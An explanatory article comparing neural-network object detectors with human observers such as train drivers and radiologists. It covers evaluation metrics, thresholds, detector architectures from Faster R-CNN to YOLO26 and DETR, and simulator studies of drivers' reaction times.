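# Neural network object detection compared with human observers in safety-critical imagery

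## What does it mean for a detector to match a human observer?

Object detection is the task of finding objects of a given kind in an image and marking where each one is. Train drivers do similar work when they watch the line ahead for people, as do inspectors who look for cracks in reactor welds and radiologists who search scans for tumours. Neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples, now do some of this work. Here, a detector is a network that does this work, and an observer is a person who searches the same image or scene. To say whether a detector matches an observer, we first have to decide what counts as finding an object, how readily the detector should report one, and which observer to compare it with.

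Suppose a person is standing on a railway track in daylight as a train approaches. The driver may notice the person from about 240 metres away, the median distance in German field experiments reported in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025). A camera on the front of the train records the same view, and the detector outputs a rectangle around the person (a bounding box), the label "person" and a confidence score, such as 0.83. As Müller (2025) points out in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, drivers also judge the risk of a collision from the person's position, movement, appearance and apparent state of mind.

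When an image contains a person, the detector scores a hit if it reports them and a miss if it reports nothing. If it draws a box around a signal post and labels it "person", that is a false alarm. The two errors have very different consequences on a railway. Müller notes that collisions with people are typically fatal, while a false alarm may cause only needless braking and a delay.

Classification is an easier task than detection, and people often confuse the two. A classifier gives one label to a whole image. If a picture shows five passengers on a platform and one worker on the rails, a classifier can correctly answer "person" even if it misses the worker. A detector has to find all six people. When a classifier correctly reports that an image is empty, that counts as a true negative, but there is no way to count the places in an image where a detector rightly drew no box. *Metrics Reloaded*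 (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a consortium of more than 70 experts, therefore rules out accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right) and specificity (the share of object-free cases correctly left alone) as scores for detection. Medical studies can still use both when they score whole examinations, and many do.

### When a box counts as a hit

A detector's box never fits the object perfectly, so testers need a rule for how close is close enough. The usual one is intersection over union, or IoU. It takes the area that the detector's box A shares with the true box B and divides it by the area the two cover together:

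IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. A common pass mark is 0.5.

The same error in pixels lowers the intersection over union (IoU) more for a small box than for a large one. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 4 pixels too far to the right, they share 96 × 100 = 9,600 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,600 = 10,400. The IoU is 0.92, which easily passes a threshold of 0.5. With the same 4-pixel error on a 10 by 10 box, the overlap is 60 pixels, the union is 140, and the IoU is 0.43, which fails. For two equal squares of width w, one shifted sideways by d pixels, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d), so the box fails once d exceeds a third of w.

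Scoring by box overlap can heavily penalise a small error when a person on the track is far away. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view would show someone 1.8 metres tall, at 240 metres, as a figure about 12 pixels high and 3 or 4 wide. A box 4 pixels to one side would not overlap the figure, so it would score 0, and the tester would record both a miss and a false alarm. The error on the ground is about 60 centimetres, and any driver shown that box would know where to look.

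Real detectors make the problem worse because their errors do not shrink in proportion to the objects. In *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023) found that the position errors of a detector trained on aerial photographs grew, relative to the object, as the objects got smaller. They proposed a variant of IoU that is more lenient with small boxes, and in their user study it agreed better with people's judgement of the boxes than plain IoU did. Maier-Hein and colleagues likewise recommend a lower pass mark for small structures.

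A different problem arises in crowds. If two people stand side by side and the detector draws one box around both, each person may fill less than half of it. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains that this can be scored as two misses and a false alarm under the 0.5 rule. A driver who saw "some people" there and braked would have made no error that mattered. Human observers do not normally draw boxes, so a fair comparison needs a definition of a hit that applies to a driver's reaction or a radiologist's mark as well as to a box.

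### Counts and thresholds

Once testers have a rule for what counts as a hit, they can calculate sensitivity, the share of real objects, or of cases containing one, that the detector or observer finds. Machine-learning papers call this recall, which can be confusing in breast screening, where a recall means calling a woman back for more tests.

The number of detections depends on the detector's threshold, the confidence score above which a box counts as a detection. The box on the track, which scored 0.83, is a hit at a threshold of 0.8 but a miss at 0.9. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more real objects but also raises more false alarms.

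Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, show how much can depend on the definition of a match. They ran a commercial AI system on 257,671 screening examinations from southern Denmark, 2,041 of them from women with cancer. The software scored each examination from 0 to 10. It had no built-in threshold for deciding alone, so the researchers tried one that matched the sensitivity of the first of the two radiologists who read each examination, and another that matched that radiologist's specificity.

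| Reader | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 1,301 | 740 | about 5,700 | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| AI, threshold 9.57 | 1,301 | 740 | about 9,000 | 63.7% | 96.5% |
| AI, threshold 9.71 | 1,197 | 844 | about 5,700 | 58.6% | 97.8% |

*Whole examinations, from Elhakim and colleagues; the false-alarm counts follow from their published rates.*

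At the lower threshold, the AI found as many cancers as the radiologist and recalled 3,369 more women. At the higher one, it raised about as many false alarms as the radiologist and found 104 fewer cancers. The two thresholds are 0.14 apart on a ten-point scale. Whether this AI is as sensitive as a radiologist or less sensitive depends on the threshold, so a claim that a detector is "more accurate" means nothing until its maker fixes one. Scores such as average precision summarise performance over many thresholds, but a detector on a train or in a clinic has to run at one of them. Its operators also have to choose that threshold beforehand, whereas the Danish researchers could set theirs using the same cases they were scoring.

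Low prevalence is another reason plain accuracy would mislead here. Prevalence is how often the object sought is present, and only 0.8% of the Danish examinations involved cancer. A reader who cleared every woman would be right 99.2% of the time, while the radiologist, by the counts in the table, was right 97.5% of the time. Prevalence also affects how far to trust an alarm. Of the women the first radiologist flagged, 18.7% had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that figure would be about 97% if half the examinations involved cancer.

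A detector and a human observer can also find the same number of targets without finding the same ones. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, tested another company's AI on largely the same examinations. At matched specificity, the AI found 62.6% of the cancers and the first radiologist found 63.5%, a difference well within chance. But in 23% of the cancer cases, only one of them found the cancer.

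### The record of what is really there

To count hits and misses, testers compare the answers of both people and detector with a reference standard, the best available record of what is really in the image. In the Danish studies, the standard was a confirmed cancer diagnosis at screening or within the following 24 months. This is a strong standard, but it somewhat favours the radiologists, because women they recalled got a diagnostic work-up and women flagged only by the AI did not. If the AI flagged a real cancer that took more than two years to surface, it was counted as a false alarm.

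Weaker standards are common. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the AI was compared with either a person's reading of the same image or a standard the reviewers could not determine. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that readers assessed blind. The higher figure measures agreement with people, so any inflammation they missed did not count against the AI.

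If annotators label railway footage by watching the recorded video, the ground truth omits anyone too faint for them to notice, and neither the driver nor the detector is penalized for missing that person. Such a test also can't show that a detector is better than its annotators, because each extra person it finds counts as a false positive.

### Three claims that people call a match

The narrowest claim is that a detector matches a human observer on a test set. This means that the detector made errors about as often as the observer on those particular images, with a particular reference standard and threshold. A good experiment can establish this, and most published comparisons test nothing broader.

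A claim that a detector matches people across operating conditions covers the places, weather, equipment and objects it is intended for. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) makes part of this claim testable. The researchers asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in pictures degraded by frost, blur, noise and five other changes, and estimated how much of each change people could tolerate. They require that the machine's performance not drop within that range either. Because the rule considers only the drop, a network that beats people on clean pictures fails if its accuracy falls under frost that people can tolerate, while a network that is equally poor with and without frost passes. Hu and colleagues define the requirement for both classifiers and detectors but applied it only to 13 classifiers.

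Equipment can matter as much as weather. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compares an AI deciding alone with the usual two radiologists and a consensus conference. On images from Siemens and GE machines, with a threshold tuned to each make, the AI found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 screenings and the radiologists found 4.85. When the researchers included images from Philips machines, the AI found 4.90 and the radiologists 5.07. The margins of error overlap so widely that this reversal could be due to chance, but the AI did considerably worse on the Philips images even with a threshold tuned to them. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers 115,973 cases, another AI maintained its performance across all five screening services. It was more sensitive than the first reader, the second reader and their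 joint decision, but it also recalled more women than the first reader did, 6.5% against 5.5%.

Equal safety in service means equal injuries and deaths, which also depend on everything that happens after detection. A train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 390 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, an assumed but plausible rate. If the driver or the detector first reports a person at 240 metres, the train still reaches that person at roughly 60 km/h, even if it brakes instantly. A detector could therefore match the driver's detection performance exactly without saving anyone. It could also notice slightly fewer people than the driver but do less harm, if the train reacted a second sooner and began braking 28 metres earlier.

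Some misses are also more dangerous than others. In Müller's three experiments, volunteers rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. The people's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings most, although the instructions had told volunteers that the AI could not take this into account. The volunteers were judging the AI on a task it had not been given, but their ratings reflected a difference that sensitivity leaves out, since it counts a missed passenger on the platform the same as a missed worker on the rails.

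### Which observer?

Detectors are most often compared with an average observer, which can make them look better than they are. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a sensitivity of 83.6% for an AI and an average of 84.3% for the radiologists, which looks like a match. But the most sensitive radiologist reached 89.1%. That radiologist also raised fewer false alarms than the average radiologist and far fewer than the AI, with a specificity of 90.8% against the AI's 71.5%. At a hospital that could send its scans to its best reader, the AI would not match human performance.

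Many hospitals do not rely on one reader. In the Danish programme, two radiologists read each examination independently and a third settles disagreements. Kühl and colleagues report sensitivities of 63.5% for the first reader, 67.8% for the second, who tended to be more experienced, and 74.0% for the full process. Their AI's sensitivity was 62.6% to 63.6%, depending on the threshold. This matched the first reader but was more than ten percentage points below the full process that women in the region actually received. That shortfall is decisive if the AI is to replace all the readers, but matters much less if it replaces only the first.

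The comparison can also depend on how precisely the reader and the detector must locate a cancer. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an average reader scored 87.5% and an AI at its developer's recommended threshold scored 88.7% when they only had to pick the correct breast. When they had to mark the correct spot, the reader scored 83.2% and the AI 87.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the threshold lowered until the AI's specificity matched the readers', the AI scored 90.9% on the stricter task, and its lead was statistically significant.

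Whether a detector matches a human observer can also depend on how tired the observer is. *Fatigue in radiology* reports an experiment in which 40 readers looked for fractures before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* reports no significant change over a sitting of 40 cases, but a single sitting is much shorter than a working day. A detector that is slightly less accurate than rested observers might match the same people at the end of a shift.

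Automated vehicles are often compared with a standard of conduct more than with the measured performance of real drivers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a benchmark under which an automated vehicle should avoid every collision that a "careful and competent" driver could. Waymo, a driverless car company, wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that nobody had yet offered a fully satisfactory way to measure whether a vehicle is "at least as safe as a human driver" across all the conditions in which its vehicles might run.

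According to Tagiew and Balaji, a new system may win approval under European railway rules by comparison with an existing one that has similar functions and works under similar operating and environmental conditions, and a human driver can serve as the existing system. A camera system takes over only some of the driver's functions, so each function has to be compared separately. Matching the driver at spotting obstacles establishes equivalence for that function only.

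## How does a neural network find objects in an image?

A detector turns a grid of pixels into a short list of boxes. To do this, it computes thousands of candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them. At several stages, it can miss a real person, such as the one on the track 240 metres ahead in the earlier picture from the front of the train.

### From pixels to feature maps

The camera produces an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Many detectors first shrink the image to save time. The company Ultralytics described the YOLO26 family of detectors in June 2026, and their published scores come from images 640 pixels across. Shrinking the camera's image to that size reduces the person from about 12 pixels tall and 3 or 4 wide to 4 pixels tall and little more than 1 wide.

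The network then applies convolutions, each of which slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the results. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, the sum is 0 on an evenly lit patch of ballast and 540 where the brightness jumps from 20 to 200, so the output is a map of vertical edges. The network learns its weights during training rather than having them set by hand.

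A network stacks many such layers. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns, such as a limb or a wheel. The grids that layers produce, called feature maps, get smaller in later layers, so each cell of a late map summarises a larger patch of the picture. These coarse maps are good for recognising an object but poor for locating it. Most neural detectors before 2017 still used only the top layer, which has the coarsest map, according to the survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019). *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) combined feature maps at several scales. Its network passes information from the coarse maps back to the finer ones, so it can detect small objects on a fine map and large objects on a coarse one.

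YOLO26 uses three maps, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, that makes 80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 8,400 cells, and the detector can report an object from any of them.

The person on the track fills less than a tenth of one of the smallest cells. With this camera, someone 1.8 metres tall appears shorter than a cell beyond about 125 metres. A smaller figure can still leave a trace in the cell, but so do the rails and sleepers in the same 64 pixels, and the figure's trace may be too weak for any later step to use. Running the detector on the full-size picture would help, but it would take about nine times as much computation.

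Cell size matters in training too. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, explain that the usual method pairs a labelled object only with cells whose centres lie inside the object's box. A box 4 pixels by 1 contains a cell centre less than a tenth of the time. Otherwise, the network learns nothing from that labelled object. When YOLO26 picks the cells, it treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long, so that tiny objects are always paired with some cells.

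Jocher and colleagues tested the change on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. Average precision (AP, a summary score out of 100) for small objects rose from 29.0 to 29.6. But when they enlarged the short sides to 8 or 32 pixels instead, AP fell to 27.7 and 28.3 respectively, so the gain seems to depend on the length chosen.

### Two stages: Faster R-CNN

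The detector must then turn the feature maps into boxes. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits this work into two stages. A small network proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, and a second network classifies each region and adjusts its box. Real-time detectors have since moved to other designs, but they still use much of Faster R-CNN's method for scoring boxes and training the network to predict them.

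At every position of the feature map, typically about 2,400 of them, the proposal network starts from nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes about 21,600 candidates. For each one it outputs the probability that the box contains an object, plus four numbers that correct the box:

t_x = (x − x_a)/w_a, t_y = (y − y_a)/h_a, t_w = log(w/w_a), t_h = log(h/h_a)

Here x and y give the centre of the predicted box, w and h are its width and height, and the letters with an "a" are the same measurements for the anchor. If the anchor is 100 pixels wide, t_x = 0.1 moves the box 10 pixels to the right and t_w = −0.22 narrows it to about 80 pixels.

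The detector passes on only the best candidates, as few as 300 in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. The second network takes the features inside each proposed region, scores the region for each kind of object and corrects the box again. If none of the 300 regions covers the person on the track, the second network never receives that part of the picture and cannot detect the person, however good it is at classifying.

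Training needs a target for every anchor, and it gets one by comparing the anchors with boxes that people have drawn. An anchor counts as an object if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that box more. It counts as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Training ignores the rest. It then adjusts the network's weights, step by step, to reduce a number called the loss:

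L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(p, p\*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σ p\* L_reg(t, t\*)

The first sum is the classification term. The network's probability that an anchor contains an object is p, and p\* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. L_cls is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, so the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The second sum is the box term, which compares the four predicted corrections t with the correct ones t\*. Multiplying by p\* makes this term zero for background anchors, which have no box to match. N_cls is the number of anchors sampled, N_reg is the number of anchor positions, and λ = 10 gives the two terms roughly equal weight.

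Later detectors changed both formulas but kept a classification term and a box term. Neither term depends on how dangerous a miss would be unless developers add a weight for it.

Errors in the labels also cause errors in the loss. Jocher and colleagues noticed that many objects in the training images for a text-prompted version of YOLO26 had no label. When a network detects an unlabelled person, the detection counts as an error in the loss, and training makes the network more likely to miss the next one. Jocher and colleagues used an already trained detector to add boxes it predicted with high confidence, and the retrained model's AP was 31.0, up from 29.7.

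### One stage: YOLO and RetinaNet

In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) dropped the proposal stage. Their network, YOLO, produced boxes and class probabilities for the whole image in a single pass. It processed 45 images per second, compared with about 5 for Faster R-CNN with its largest network. YOLO raised fewer false alarms on empty background but placed its boxes less accurately. *Object Detection in 20 Years* reports that this inaccuracy was worse for small objects.

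Skipping the proposals creates a problem in training, because nothing filters out the background first. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced a one-stage detector called RetinaNet, which scores about 100,000 candidates per image, only a few of which cover an object. At the start of training, RetinaNet gives every candidate about a 1% chance of being an object. Each background candidate then adds only 0.01 to the ordinary loss, −log(p_t), where p_t is the probability given to the right answer, but 100,000 of them together add about 1,005. A single candidate covering the person on the track adds 4.6. Training can therefore reduce the total far more by making the network slightly more confident that ballast is background than by making it find the person.

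The focal loss multiplies each candidate's cost by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets better:

FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ log(p_t)

With γ = 2, the factor is 0.0001 for a background candidate at 99% and 0.98 for the person at 1%.

| Loss | 100,000 background candidates | One candidate on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,005 | 4.6 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

*Illustrative totals at the start of training.*

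The person now accounts for most of the total. Lin and colleagues also weighted objects by 0.25 and background by 0.75. The rarer class can have the smaller weight because the easy background already counts for almost nothing, which leaves less imbalance to correct. On COCO, the same network scored 34.0 with the focal loss and 31.1 with the best version of the ordinary loss. This method corrects for the rarity of objects within each image, but no weighting of candidates can make up for a training set with hardly any pictures of people lying on a track.

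RetinaNet also has trouble with distant people. Its smallest anchors are 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. A person measuring 12 × 4 pixels covers only 48, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, and the published rule labels any anchor below 0.4 as background. Training therefore teaches the network that the spot is empty, unless the program makes an exception for the anchor with the most overlap, as Faster R-CNN does. Recent YOLO versions predict each box directly from a cell, without anchors. This removes the mismatch but not the problem of objects smaller than a cell.

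### Duplicates and the threshold

A detector usually produces several good boxes for one person, because neighbouring cells respond to the same figure. Most convolutional detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The program sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest and deletes every other box whose overlap with it (IoU) exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. It then repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

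Suppose three workers stand on a track and two of them partly overlap in the picture. All the boxes in this example are 40 pixels wide, 100 tall and level with one another.

| Box | Covers | Left to right edge | Score | IoU with box 1 | After NMS at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First worker | 100–140 | 0.92 | – | Kept |
| 2 | First worker again | 103–143 | 0.88 | 37/43 = 0.86 | Deleted |
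| 3 | Second worker | 112–152 | 0.85 | 28/52 = 0.54 | Deleted |
| 4 | Third worker | 180–220 | 0.61 | 0 | Kept |

The program correctly deletes box 2, but it also deletes box 3 for the same reason, so the output shows two people instead of three. The network had given the second worker a score of 0.85, well above that of the third worker, whose box is kept. With boxes of this shape, the program deletes a neighbour's box whenever the two people stand less than a third of a box width apart in the picture. A train would still brake for the first worker, but a system that checks that all workers have returned to safety before letting a train pass would count one person too few.

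Raising the IoU limit to 0.6 keeps box 3, but it also lets through duplicates that overlap by 0.55. *Soft-NMS* (2017) instead lowers the scores of overlapping boxes in proportion to the overlap, without deleting any outright. If the program multiplies each score by 1 − IoU, for example, the second worker's score drops from 0.85 to 0.39 and the duplicate's from 0.88 to about 0.12. A score threshold of 0.3 then keeps the worker and removes the duplicate, but a threshold of 0.5 removes both.

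The confidence threshold is applied last. Operators can lower it to recover a correct box that scored just below it, but changing the threshold cannot recover a worker whose box was removed by non-maximum suppression (NMS) or who was not captured in the feature maps.

Thresholds in research papers are often much lower than an operator would choose. RetinaNet's benchmark evaluation keeps every box that scores above 0.05, while Jocher and colleagues use 0.25 for their sample pictures. A box around a person that scores 0.2 would count towards the benchmark result with a threshold of 0.05, but would not appear on the screen with a threshold of 0.25.

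### Set prediction: DETR

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced DETR, a detector designed to work without anchors or a separate step to remove duplicates. DETR outputs a fixed set of 100 predictions for each image, each either a labelled box or "no object". To avoid marking the same person twice, the network has to compute these predictions jointly, which it does with attention.

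Attention lets each part of an image draw on every other part. For each cell of the feature map, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of cell i with the key of cell j to get a measure of how relevant j is to i, and turns these measures into weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_k exp(q_i · k_k / √d)

The sum in the denominator runs over all cells, and d is the length of the lists. The new content of cell i is the average of all the values, weighted by α. A convolution, by contrast, mixes only neighbouring cells.

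DETR processes an image in four steps. First, a convolutional network reduces the image to a map with cells 32 pixels wide. Several layers of attention then mix information across the whole map, which already separates one object from the next. In the third step, 100 learned starting points, called object queries, exchange information with the map and with one another through further layers of attention, which allows one query to drop an object that another already covers. Finally, a small network turns each query into a class and a box.

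Training requires matching each object to the answer that should have found it. DETR pairs them one to one, choosing the pairs with the lowest total mismatch score. A pair's mismatch score is the box error minus the answer's probability for the object's class. Here is an invented example with two workers, A and B, and three of the answers.

| Answer | Probability of "person" | Cost with worker A | Cost with worker B |
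|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The pairing with the lowest total (−1.1) matches A with answer 1 and B with answer 3. Answer 2 is a high-confidence duplicate of worker A but is unmatched, so the loss pushes it towards "no object". The loss also pushes answer 3, which is in the right place but has low confidence, towards "person". After enough training steps, the network stops producing most duplicates, and no clean-up is needed.

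Once the pairs are fixed, the loss again has a classification term and a box term. The box term is the sum of the distance between the boxes, as a fraction of the image size, and a measure based on IoU. The IoU part is necessary for tiny objects. If our distant person's box is 4 pixels wide and the predicted box is 4 pixels to one side, the distance is 4/1,920 of the image width. With DETR's weights, that adds 0.01 to the loss, while the IoU part adds 2.

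Carion and colleagues tested whether DETR still benefits from NMS. NMS improved the output of the first decoding layer, where the queries had not yet exchanged information. On the final layers, it lowered the score slightly because its fixed overlap rule deleted correct detections. Set prediction has no such rule, so whether the network reports both of two overlapping workers depends on what it has learned about crowds.

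DETR had two weaknesses relevant to missed objects. Attention compares every cell with every other, so halving the cell width requires 16 times as much computation, and the basic version kept coarse 32-pixel cells. Our distant person would fill about 2% of one cell. DETR and a strengthened Faster R-CNN both scored 42.0 on COCO, but DETR scored lower on small objects (20.5 against 26.6) and higher on large ones (61.1 against 53.4).

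The fixed number of answers also limits how many objects DETR can detect. Carion and colleagues tested it on images of a grid filled with copies of one object. DETR detected every copy when there were up to about 50, but only 30 on average when all 100 places were full. The test images looked nothing like the training photographs, which had 7 objects on average and never more than 63, so the drop may be due as much to the unfamiliar images as to the number of objects.

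### Detectors in 2026

DETR was also slow to train. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, describes later improvements. Deformable DETR (2021) compares each position with a few sampled points instead of with the whole map, which cut training time roughly tenfold. RT-DETR (2024) made the design fast enough for live video, and D-FINE refines each box edge in several passes.

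The YOLO family has adopted one-to-one matching. YOLO26 lets users choose between two output branches. The default branch has learned to avoid duplicate boxes and outputs at most 300 boxes without NMS. The other removes duplicates with NMS, which is a fixed rule, and scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on COCO. The published averages do not show which branch misses fewer overlapping people.

With NMS, the five sizes of YOLO26 score from 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO. RetinaNet and DETR, the most accurate detectors of 2017 and 2020 described above, reached about 41 and 45 in their largest versions. *GTR* (September 2026) reports 53.6 to 59.4 for a newer family of detectors in four sizes. Without extra training on a second large image collection, the family scores 50.7 to 56.2, so part of its lead over older designs comes from more data.

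*RF-DETR* (2025), which describes another fast set-prediction detector, warns that designers now tune architectures and training schedules to COCO and may be overfitting to it without noticing. Recent detectors also still miss some objects and report others twice. *RT-DETRv4* (2025) compares the output of several recent real-time detectors in sample pictures and circles both kinds of error.

Detection speed depends heavily on the hardware. The largest YOLO26 model takes 11.8 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor and 526 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor. A train at 100 km/h travels about 30 centimetres in the shorter time and almost 15 metres in the longer one.

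All of these detectors look for a fixed set of object types, but others take the types as text when they run. In YOLOE-26, the text-prompted relative of YOLO26, a language network turns a phrase such as "person in orange vest" into a list of numbers. The detector computes a similar list for every cell and scores the cell by how closely the two lists match. YOLOE-26 reaches 40.6 AP on LVIS, but this score is not comparable with the COCO scores because LVIS has over a thousand object types.

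Prompting adds another way to miss an object, because the phrase may not fit it. Jocher and colleagues point out that text is poorly suited to things that are hard to describe briefly, such as new kinds of industrial defect. A crack in a weld could well be one of them. Their detector also accepts an example image instead of a phrase, with a slightly lower score of 38.5.

General-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also output boxes. Many write the coordinates one after another, like the words in a sentence. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) reports that such models had rarely matched ordinary detectors on COCO. It attributes this partly to their difficulty controlling the structure of their output without the guidance they had in training. If a model ends its list too early, it misses every remaining object. Its boxes also usually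 lack a usable confidence score, and without one there is no threshold to lower.

The measured gap was large in late 2025. *CoT4Det* (2025) tested a multimodal model of about 7 billion parameters on COCO. Before extra training for detection, the model found 39.5% of the objects and scored 19.1 AP, with only 6.0 on small objects. With extra training, larger images and a step-by-step procedure, it found 62.9% and scored 32.7 AP, with 16.7 on small objects. RetinaNet had already scored higher in 2017. Newer models built for detection do better. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* describes one, Rex-Omni, as competitive with traditional detectors. *Mixture-of-Thought-Tokens* (2026) reports results close to Rex-Omni's for text prompts, with half the training data.

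On less familiar images, however, general models can outperform purpose-built detectors. *DetPO* (2026) compares the two on RF20-VL, a collection of 20 specialised datasets, without retraining either on it. The best purpose-built text-prompted detector scored 17.2, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.4 and the smaller Qwen3-VL scored 21.6. Both general models used prompts that a program had optimised for the task. General models can be the better choice when there are no labelled images to train a detector. But 26.4 is a low score, and an operator who has labelled images would normally train a detector on them, which this comparison did not allow.

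## How reliably do people find objects in safety-critical images?

A person may spot an object immediately the first time they see a scene and late, or never, the second time, whereas a detector with fixed weights and a fixed threshold gives the same boxes whenever it receives the same image. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how much people's performance varies as well as how good it is on average. For train drivers, the most detailed public data come from ATO-Sense, a research project commissioned by the German government's rail research centre.

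### Train drivers in two simulators

The project put 43 qualified drivers in simulators, 18 at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). As they drove, orange or brown cubes appeared on or beside the track 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw one. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres wide, about the height of a child or an adult. The orange was similar to the colour of a safety vest, and the brown had about half as much contrast with the background.

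The researchers also varied the speed and the train protection system. With PZB, a German system, drivers follow signals beside the line. With ETCS, its European counterpart, the signals appear on a display in the cab. In a third condition, participants drove "on sight", relying on their own view of the track and going no faster than 40 km/h.

Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reaction times from these experiments. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, analysed 690 measurements from the same 43 drivers. The geometric mean for each condition ranged from 1.14 seconds, for a large orange cube at 160 km/h, to 15.73 seconds, for a small brown one at 40 km/h. A few very slow reactions distort a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.

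With other conditions equal, drivers took 25% longer to react to brown cubes than to orange ones. Compared with their reaction time at 100 km/h, they took 136% longer at 40 km/h and 29% less time at 160 km/h. They reacted 47% faster when driving on sight than with PZB, but this result is hard to interpret because the on-sight drive always came last. The difference between PZB and ETCS could be due to chance.

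Cube size affected reaction times most. By Cogan and colleagues' coefficients, halving the cube's width lengthened reaction times by about 40% in the Berlin simulator and about 190% in the one at DLR. One likely reason for the difference is that the cubes at DLR looked too big. From a real cab, an object 1.8 metres wide at 800 metres spans 7.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The large cube spanned 7.6 arcminutes in Berlin but 13.4 at DLR, as if it were 460 metres away. Every average below two seconds came from the large cube at DLR. The Berlin times are the more realistic target for a detector, and they ranged from 4.6 to 13.4 seconds for the small cube.

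The effect of speed depends on whether we measure time or distance. Here are the results for the small brown cube in Berlin:

| Speed and system | Average reaction time | Distance travelled | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, on sight | 13.4 s | 149 m | 651 m |
| 40 km/h, PZB | 11.1 s | 123 m | 677 m |
| 100 km/h, PZB | 7.8 s | 216 m | 584 m |
| 100 km/h, ETCS | 6.7 s | 187 m | 613 m |
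| 160 km/h, ETCS | 4.8 s | 212 m | 588 m |

*Reaction times from Cogan and colleagues; the distances follow from the speeds.*

Drivers reacted sooner at high speed, perhaps because an object appears to grow faster when a train approaches it quickly. But the train also travelled farther each second, so drivers had less distance left to brake than at 40 km/h.

Professional experience seems to have made little difference to this task. *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) analysed the responses of 68 people who were not train drivers to videos from the DLR simulator. Their median reaction times were 4.33 seconds for small cubes and 1.53 for large ones, compared with 4.91 and 1.45 for the drivers. The drivers also had to operate the train, so the comparison slightly disadvantages them. Among the drivers, reaction time had almost no correlation with age (0.06) or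 years of experience (0.11).

### What the simulators leave out

Several conditions probably made the drivers faster than they would be in service. They knew that cubes would appear and in what colours, and they met one every three to six minutes, far more often than drivers meet obstacles on a real line. All the cubes stood on straight, nearly level track with a clear view, and the drivers did not have to decide whether a cube was dangerous or whether to brake. However, they did not know the routes, and route knowledge helps drivers anticipate where objects may appear.

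The published data also omit the number of cubes that drivers missed, as Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge, so nobody can calculate the drivers' sensitivity from them. If all 18 Berlin drivers met 17 cubes and all 25 DLR drivers met 18, there were 756 chances to react, 45 more than the number of recorded reactions. If all 45 were misses, the drivers missed 6% of the cubes. This is a rough upper limit, since some of the gap surely comes from technical faults and data cleaning. Even so, a 6% miss rate for cubes that drivers expected and met every few minutes would be weak evidence of how often they would miss an unexpected person after months without an incident.

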